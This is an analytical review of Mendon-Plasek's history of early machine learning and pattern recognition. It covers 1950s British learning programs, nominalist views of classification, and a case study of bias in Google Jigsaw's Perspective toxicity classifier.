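Mendon-Plasek's own chapter contains some of the strongest evidence against a simple version of this history. In 1968, commercial machines for reading typed text still compared each character with fixed masks, or ideal shapes, and he excludes these machines from the machine learning tradition. Jacob Rabinow, who built reading machines, wrote that year that no one had ever asked his company for a "self-programming" reader, "not even semi-seriously". Most businesses needed only one typeface, and 5 to 10 were usually more than enough for the rest. An envelope had too few characters to learn from, and each envelope was unrelated to the next. Rabinow knew of no self-programming machine, though he thought one would be fun to make.

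Learning therefore did not make OCR a business. Selfridge's better-known later design, Pandemonium, also found few imitators. Mendon-Plasek accepts this and calls the researchers' ideas about learning "aspirational". His thesis still holds as an account of what researchers hoped for and how they framed problems. Most papers in the proceedings that contain Rabinow's remarks used OCR as their applied example, and Munson's project shows that some sponsors paid for machines that learned from handwriting. But the evidence does not support a broader claim that learning machines prevailed in the 1960s because they read better or because customers wanted them.

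### From letters to people: the case of Perspective

The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer argued that when people settle what counts as knowledge, they also settle how to organize their society. Mendon-Plasek applies this principle to classification. A machine that can copy the way people sort letters can in principle copy any judgment that people can express as a choice among classes. A decision about a person then has the same form as a decision about a mark on paper. Whoever chooses the labels, the features and the penalties for errors also settles part of a social question, even if the work looks purely technical.

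The analogy is weakest when it comes to labels. Someone who writes a letter of the alphabet usually means one particular character, so a label for it can be right or wrong. But people often disagree about whether a remark is abusive, and their disagreement may be part of what a researcher needs to know.

His modern example is Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that has scored online comments for "toxicity" since 2017. It grew out of a project with the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit behind Wikipedia. For *Ex Machina* (2016), Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon had at least ten people rate each of 115,737 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. They trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to label all 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. By their measures, the classifier predicted people's judgments about as well as three raters combined.

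The raters in this study judged whether a comment contained a personal attack or harassment, although Mendon-Plasek describes their ratings as judgments of toxicity, from "very healthy" to "very toxic". Toxicity labels came from a related project, which defined a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that was likely to make someone leave a discussion. His larger point holds for both projects, since each classifier learned to predict the reactions of a particular group of raters.

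After the launch, users found that Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that mentioned certain identities. "I am a gay black woman" scored 87%, and "I am a man" scored 20%. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the problem to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments, so the classifier had learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

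To reduce the bias, they added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used identity words and that they assumed were harmless. They then tested the classifier on 77,000 artificial sentences. Their measure of how unevenly it raised false alarms across identity words fell from 74.1 to 52.9, so much of the bias remained. When they added the same number of random passages instead, the measure rose slightly, to 77.7. Overall accuracy hardly changed.

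Mendon-Plasek says the developers justified the repair as a way to make the data more faithful to social reality. But the new passages came from encyclopedia articles, not conversations, so they didn't make the data a better sample of how people talk online. Dixon and colleagues changed the balance because they had decided that a word like "gay" should not raise a comment's score. Their decision was reasonable, and it supports Mendon-Plasek's argument because they made a social judgment by choosing training data.

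He also writes that Perspective needs contextual significance to work, but its design made this difficult. Wulczyn and colleagues deliberately built their model without the surrounding discussion or the commenter's past behavior, partly so that others could use it beyond Wikipedia. Perspective also scored text in isolation, so an insult between friends received the same score as the same words from a stranger.

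Others used Perspective API far beyond comment sections. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers and found 140 that used the service as a measuring instrument. Some studied political discussion, and others filtered language models' training text or graded the models' output. On tweets by members of Congress, its scores matched human judgments of incivility poorly, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of at most 0.33 out of 1. It also flagged African-American English too often. When developers filter training text with such a tool, they remove more of that dialect, and if they grade the finished model with the same tool, they will not notice the loss.

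This is good independent evidence for Mendon-Plasek's warning about reused patterns, but reuse was not the only problem, because the fault with identity words appeared even in the task Jigsaw had built the service for. Hartmann and colleagues also caution that Perspective's failures are unusually well documented because Jigsaw published so much about it, so the record isn't evidence that closed competitors are better.

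In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will run Perspective until December 31, 2026, and will not help users move to a replacement. It says it is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen.

### Why he thinks the history is political

Mendon-Plasek ends by asking what histories of machine learning are for. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wanted technical histories that help computer scientists learn from past successes and failures. Mendon-Plasek has no objection to these, but he thinks that stories about a field also shape what its members believe is possible and how they think a researcher should live. One familiar story is that Geoffrey Hinton could not find a job because he worked on neural networks, and readers learn from it to admire persistence. Another is that the "AI winters", periods when funding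 and interest collapsed, happened because researchers promised too much. Mendon-Plasek instead points to a reorganization at the US Department of Defense in which AI was an afterthought.

He gives examples of such stories but does not measure their influence on researchers. The practical part of his argument is easier to support. People who ask today whether a system trained on one group will work for another face much the same problem Munson had with his 12 writers. Someone who believes that little happened in machine learning between the mid-1950s and the late 1970s is unlikely to look for earlier attempts to solve it.

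The usual stories also leave out people such as Miss B. Jensen and Mrs. M. Kannel, whom Dinneen thanked in his 1955 paper for programming, coding and operating the computer. He wrote that he could not have obtained the results without them. Mendon-Plasek wanted to learn more about the two women, but the COVID-19 pandemic kept him from returning to the archives before the chapter appeared.

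## The dissertation and the 2023 article: machine learning before and outside AI

In his Tomash lecture of May 2021, Mendon-Plasek asked, "If early machine learning wasn't artificial intelligence, what was it?" He answered that its researchers wanted machines that could make humanlike judgments about messy or contradictory data, and that could work out what mattered for a task even when their programmers did not understand the task. He made the full case a year later in his dissertation, *Genealogies of Machine Learning, 1950–1995*.

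### Categories, induction and messy data

Mendon-Plasek argues in the dissertation that pattern recognition researchers were nominalists. Nominalists think categories are labels people find useful, with no universal essence behind them. For a nominalist, handwritten As belong together because readers have a use for grouping them, and someone with another use for them might group them differently.

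Mendon-Plasek reports that one researcher formally proved that classification depends on value judgments, which logic and observation alone cannot settle. This fits the "ugly duckling theorem" that the physicist Satosi Watanabe published in the 1960s. Two swans and a duckling can illustrate the theorem. If a property is any way of picking out some, all or none of the three birds, there are eight properties. The two swans share two of them, the one that picks out just that pair and the one that picks out all three birds. A swan and the duckling also share exactly two. With n objects there are 2ⁿ properties, and every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² of them, so no pair is more alike than any other. The swans belong together only if someone decides that certain properties, such as size or color, count for more.

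Even given the theorem, some choices of properties serve a given purpose better than others. How many of Watanabe's colleagues were nominalists is a historical question that the theorem cannot settle.

According to Mendon-Plasek, these researchers treated classification as induction in general, or reasoning from particular cases to broader conclusions. They thought that reading a letter, investigating nature and making sense of daily life were all the same kind of activity. This helps explain why people who built reading machines thought their work could contribute to science and politics.

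Researchers from the 1960s to the 1980s also defended subjectivity. A program that learns from examples picks up their peculiarities, and these researchers often saw this as an advantage. Some preferred a large, error-filled dataset to a small, carefully prepared one because they hoped that a program with more varied experience would learn a wider range of useful actions. That hope is reasonable if the errors are varied and the program can learn from exceptions, but it is a poor defense when the errors are all biased in the same direction, as they would be in the records of managers who regularly turned down qualified women.

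### Why AI took up learning

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, much of AI became machine learning. Mendon-Plasek thinks this happened because AI researchers changed their values and came to see induction from large, varied datasets as a better way to understand the world and act on it. He says the cause was not better performance by learning programs.

The approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s owed nothing to statistics, according to *Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM. Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, studied the papers of AI's longest-running conference series and described the move to data-driven methods as a paradigm shift. He used the term, which comes from the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, to mean a change in a community's assumptions and values. Researchers often pass these on without stating them, through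 the successes they choose as models for others. Cristianini's account supports Mendon-Plasek's emphasis on values but doesn't explain what made them change.

Bernard Koch and David Peterson emphasize funding more. In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, they trace the change to funding cuts in the 1980s and to the US government's demand for measurable progress, which led to benchmarks. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) also dates the first widely used benchmarks to the late 1980s, when David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to download.

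Benchmarks make it hard to separate values from performance. Suppose a hospital compares two programs. One follows written rules and can show a doctor which rules led to its advice. The other learns from data and predicts illnesses more accurately, but can't show how it reached its predictions. The hospital can't say which performs better until it decides how much it values explanations. If it scores the programs only on accuracy, the one that learns from data wins.

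Impressive results may also persuade people to value the methods that produced them. According to *Statistics at a Crossroads; Who is for the Challenge?* (2025), companies were using machine learning to detect fraud, manage supply chains and recommend products by the 1990s and 2000s. Most of these uses came too late to have started the change, but they probably helped it last. To rule out performance as a cause, Mendon-Plasek would need to show that AI researchers turned to learning before it had beaten rules at tasks they already cared about. The evidence better supports the claim that performance alone cannot explain the change, because the researchers were also changing how they measured performance.

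### MacKay's artefact

In the 2023 article, Mendon-Plasek looks for the beginnings of these attitudes in Britain between 1950 and 1953. His first case is Donald MacKay, who had worked on radar for the Admiralty during the war and was completing a doctorate on analogue computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. They could do some calculations faster and more cheaply than digital computers, but usually to only a few decimal places.

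In an unpublished 1949 report on combining the two kinds of computer, MacKay imagined an "artefact" that would gather scientific facts, draw new conclusions from them and exchange information with a person. It would respond whenever a signal plus some random noise passed a threshold. MacKay compared the noise to a random thought that "leads somewhere".

An invented example shows why the amount of noise matters. Suppose the artefact pursues an idea when signal plus noise exceeds 10. A promising idea has a signal of 8 and a worthless one 0. The noise is equally likely to take any value in its range.

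| Range of noise | Promising idea pursued | Worthless idea pursued |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | never | never |
| −3 to 3 | 17% of the time | never |
| −20 to 20 | 45% of the time | 25% of the time |

With no noise, the artefact is predictable and has no imagination. With too much, it follows nonsense, which MacKay likened to hallucination. He favored a strong signal, with noise added when useful, so that the artefact would have "bright ideas" and then follow them up logically. He called his comparisons with people "purely metaphorical" and the whole description "totally inadequate".

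In a paper he submitted in 1951, MacKay explained how an artefact could learn a concept such as "triangle". One method, which he attributed to Warren McCulloch and Norbert Wiener, compares each shape with a template of an ideal triangle, but it can fail on shapes the designer did not foresee. MacKay instead imagined a blindfolded man who runs his finger around the outline. The finger moves straight and then turns, three times, until it is back where it began. For this man, a triangle is anything he can trace with that sequence of movements, whether it is large, small or lopsided.

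MacKay called such sequences replications. The artefact could rearrange familiar movements into a new sequence and try it out on the world. Mendon-Plasek identifies this as abduction, forming a new hypothesis that would explain an observation. The artefact could also build on sequences that worked. For instance, the steps that identify a letter could become a single step in a longer routine for working out the grammar of a sentence.

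Because each artefact would build its concepts from its own past actions, two artefacts could learn from the same data and understand it differently. Mendon-Plasek concludes that the experience that made an artefact original also prevented it from being objective. MacKay accepted that several descriptions of one thing could be valid and compared this to light, which behaves as a wave in some situations and as particles in others.

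"Not objective" could, however, mean only that an artefact's concepts depend on its history, while its answers could still be right or wrong. Two artefacts that trace shapes differently might agree about every triangle on a page. MacKay's later view that patterns are relative to a purpose but not subjective fits this weaker meaning better. The artefact was also a thought experiment, so it could not show whether random noise would produce more good ideas than bad ones.

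### Oettinger's two programs

Anthony Oettinger wrote working programs. Between his undergraduate and doctoral studies at Harvard, he spent a year in Cambridge, England, where he had access to EDSAC, an early digital computer. His supervisor, Maurice Wilkes, gave him Alan Turing's 1950 paper on whether machines can think, which Oettinger found "funny as hell in parts". He often worked in the laboratory from ten in the morning until midnight.

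Oettinger's first program learned which simulated shops stocked which articles. He argued that it could pass a version of Turing's imitation game, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person, if the questioner could ask only where to find a given article. He considered this a sign of the program's limits, since it could only shop.

Oettinger gave most of his 1952 paper to a more general program that learned responses by trial and error. It received one number as a stimulus and returned another, and a person then entered a third to show approval or disapproval. Nobody told the program what task it was supposed to learn. Its equations included random fluctuations, which let it try different responses, and decay, which made it slowly forget.

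A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these parts work together. The machine has three possible responses, A, B and C, each with a strength of 5. On each trial it adds a random amount between −1 and 1 to each strength and gives the response with the highest total. If the trainer approves, that response gains 2 points. Then every strength falls by 10%.

Suppose the machine happens to answer B and the trainer approves. B now has a strength of 6.3 and the others have 4.5, so A or C can still win if the fluctuations are large enough. After the trainer approves B again, the strengths are 7.47 and 4.05. Fluctuations can close a gap of at most 2, so the machine now always answers B and has formed a habit. If the trainer stops responding, the gap shrinks by 10% per trial, and after six trials the other answers become possible again. The machine needs the fluctuations to try anything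 new and the decay to lose old habits without being corrected.

Oettinger thought that many such programs could learn complicated tasks together by feeding their outputs to one another. Mendon-Plasek values the general program because Oettinger judged it by whether it could learn to do things nobody had told it to do, rather than by its score on a fixed task. But the trainer's approvals still defined success, so a person had to know which answers to reward.

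The results were also modest. The program linked some numbers to others, which, as Mendon-Plasek remarks, "was hardly shopping". In a letter of May 1952, after months of EDSAC breakdowns and many revisions, Oettinger called the final paper "somewhat pessimistic" and said he "had hoped for better results". The narrow program did work, but the one he considered more general remained mostly unproven.

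### The Booths and new ideas

Andrew and Kathleen Booth built computers at Birkbeck College in London, often from the parts of earlier ones. They became interested in machine "judgement" because a digital computer wasted most of its speed if it had to wait for a person after each calculation. They wanted it to choose its next step from its own results.

The 1953 textbook *Automatic Digital Calculators* used the term "machine learning" and described at least two kinds. One was like training a dog with rewards and punishments, where the dog does not know what its trainer wants. The other was like teaching a partly educated child a specific task, such as multiplication, where the learner has a stated goal and a way to reach it. A shopping program that recorded which shops had lacked an item and avoided them the next time illustrated the second kind.

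Their example of training by reward was a program that begins with random digits and ends by printing π. This is a curious example for authors who cared about originality, because the trainer, whether a person or a mathematical function, must be able to recognize the correct digits.

The Booths thought that definitions of intelligence were "a matter of taste" and proposed comparing people and machines by their capacity for creative work. This work could be deducing new conclusions from known facts or, much more rarely, the "production of completely new ideas not deducible from known data". They thought such ideas came from random processes. They suggested that a genius who heard that the moon was made of green cheese might examine the claim in detail and discover a law of nature in the process.

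Mendon-Plasek takes this to mean that a creative machine must be free to change what counts as an answer. In his 2021 lecture, he used the Booths' phrase about completely new ideas to describe the creativity that early machine learning researchers in general prized. This relies heavily on a few pages at the end of a textbook mostly about hardware and methods of calculation. The Booths had a program that could remember shops, but none that could produce a completely new idea.

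### The contrast with Herbert Simon

Mendon-Plasek contrasts these researchers with Herbert Simon, one of the creators of the Logic Theory Machine. Simon held that there is one rational course of action for anyone who has all the relevant information and values, but that no individual can take in that much. He thought organizations could partly overcome this limit by dividing the work of deciding. Mendon-Plasek writes that Simon's view fit his democratic ideals but gave less importance to individual agency.

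Suppose two officials disagree about where to build a clinic. Simon would expect them to move toward agreement if their organization pooled what they knew and stated its aims clearly. MacKay would accept that each official might have a valid description of the town, built from different experience, and that more facts might not reconcile the two descriptions. Mendon-Plasek says the early machine learning researchers treated objective rationality as a special case of subjectivity, in which the differences between viewpoints happen not to matter.

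The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Simon's single rational answer also depends on values. If one official cares most about travel times and the other about cost, they cannot use Simon's theory to choose between those aims. The two sides differ more clearly in the problems they preferred, since Simon looked for tasks he could state exactly, while MacKay and the others began with tasks they could not define.

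The contrast is also specific to the English-speaking world. Mendon-Plasek's article appeared in a journal issue on the history of AI that included work by Olessia Kirtchik on the Soviet Union. The issue's editors, Ali, Dick and colleagues (2023), summarize that work in *Histories of artificial intelligence*. From the 1970s, Soviet researchers used the name "AI" for systems that managed complex problems nobody could fully formalize, so an interest in ill-defined problems did not mark a researcher there as an outsider to AI.

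### Was it a tradition?

All three projects were short-lived. Oettinger went back to Harvard and worked on machine translation and data processing, the Booths built more computers and also worked on translation, and MacKay turned to perception and communication. Mendon-Plasek calls their work on learning "professionally transitory but intellectually generative". He has three kinds of evidence that it was intellectually generative.

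MacKay gave his 1949 report to McCulloch, who circulated it in the United States. Oettinger planned to attend a February 1952 meeting of the Ratio Club, a British cybernetics discussion group, with MacKay as one of the hosts. Later that month, while revising his paper, he visited MacKay at King's College London and found him "very much interested in the same ideas as I". Given these contacts, the similar uses of noise and habit in their work were probably not a coincidence.

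Mendon-Plasek also notes that the Booths appear to have taken both the shopping program and the conditioned-reflex program from Oettinger without crediting him. This shows that the examples spread, but it also means that two of the three cases rest on much the same programs. The three cases are therefore weaker evidence of a widespread movement than three independent inventions would be.

The last kind of evidence is later use, which matters most for showing that there was a tradition. Mendon-Plasek writes that these conceptions of learning shaped pattern recognition for the next three decades. In support he cites his 2020 chapter, where he traces the mechanization of "significance" from Selfridge into the research of the 1960s. MacKay's continuing work on patterns is one direct link. The link is weaker for Oettinger and the Booths. Kathleen Booth apparently worked in 1958 or 1959 on neural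 networks that read characters, but Mendon-Plasek says he could not confirm this.

The name is even weaker evidence. Besides the Booths, he cites Floyd Steele, who used "machine learning" at a computing conference in Los Angeles in February 1953. Two uses in one year, in London and California, suggest only that the phrase was in circulation.

Other accounts date the field much later. *Statistics at a Crossroads* credits researchers who considered themselves part of AI with popularizing the term "machine learning" in the 1980s. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, AI researchers interested in learning began forming their own community in 1981, when they held the first International Workshop on Machine Learning. Pattern recognition already had flourishing journals. Machine learning began "to look more like pattern recognition, once again" only in the late 1980s.

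This timeline supports part of Mendon-Plasek's argument, since pattern recognition used the methods before AI adopted them. But his idea of a rebranding, in which pattern recognition entered AI under a new name, is incomplete if AI researchers already had a community called machine learning in 1981. That community also changed its methods until they resembled those of pattern recognition. Jones traces the later culture of prediction to a wider mixture of parts of applied statistics, AI and database management.

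Mendon-Plasek's account of machine learning does not require a single tradition. In an abstract for a working group, he wrote that machine learning was a "trading zone" well into the 1990s, using the historian Peter Galison's term for places where groups exchange methods without agreeing on what the methods mean. He added that the term "machine learning" began to take on a narrower meaning by 1953 only among pattern recognition researchers, when a program's creativity came to mean its ability to redefine the scope of its task.

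The evidence fits a description of early machine learning as a trading zone better than as a continuous field that began in 1953. The trading zone description allows for scattered projects, several meanings of "learning" and a late start for the field's own workshops. But it also makes the argument harder to refute, because almost any exchange of methods can count as trade. The best evidence that particular methods and standards passed between groups comes from the 1960s work on character recognition, not the three early projects.

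### The special issue and later work

The special issue's editors wanted to replace the usual accounts of AI's origin, at Dartmouth in 1956 or in Turing's 1950 paper, with several longer histories. They connect AI to industry, colonialism and, above all, management, which they trace to the 1500s. Their main themes include the hidden human labor behind automated systems and the kinds of knowledge that definitions of "intelligence" leave out.

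Ali and colleagues group Mendon-Plasek's article with studies of Soviet research on creativity and of office computing at Xerox. They read it as showing that a machine able to form new categories seemed to offer a way to rethink scientific and social classifications instead of reproducing them. Their summary is careful, but it is not an independent endorsement, because the editors include Jones, Dick and Penn, who had organized the 2019 workshop with Mendon-Plasek.

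Luke Stark, another contributor, is more critical of the same kind of reasoning. He argues that machine learning turns guesses about the past into apparently necessary claims about people's futures, and he wants to restrict such "automated conjecture". Mendon-Plasek cites him on machine learning as abduction. Stark worries about institutions that treat a machine's guesses as conclusions rather than as the start of a discussion with people, which is what the researchers of the 1950s hoped for.

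The machine learning researchers Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog write in *The Missing Interdiscipline* that the way practitioners tell their history keeps machine learning closely tied to AI and only loosely tied to pattern recognition. Mendon-Plasek's work would reverse that emphasis.

His book in progress will cover the Second World War to the present, according to Purdue University. So he will have to add about three decades to the dissertation. His Purdue profile lists no publication after the 2023 article, but it may be out of date.
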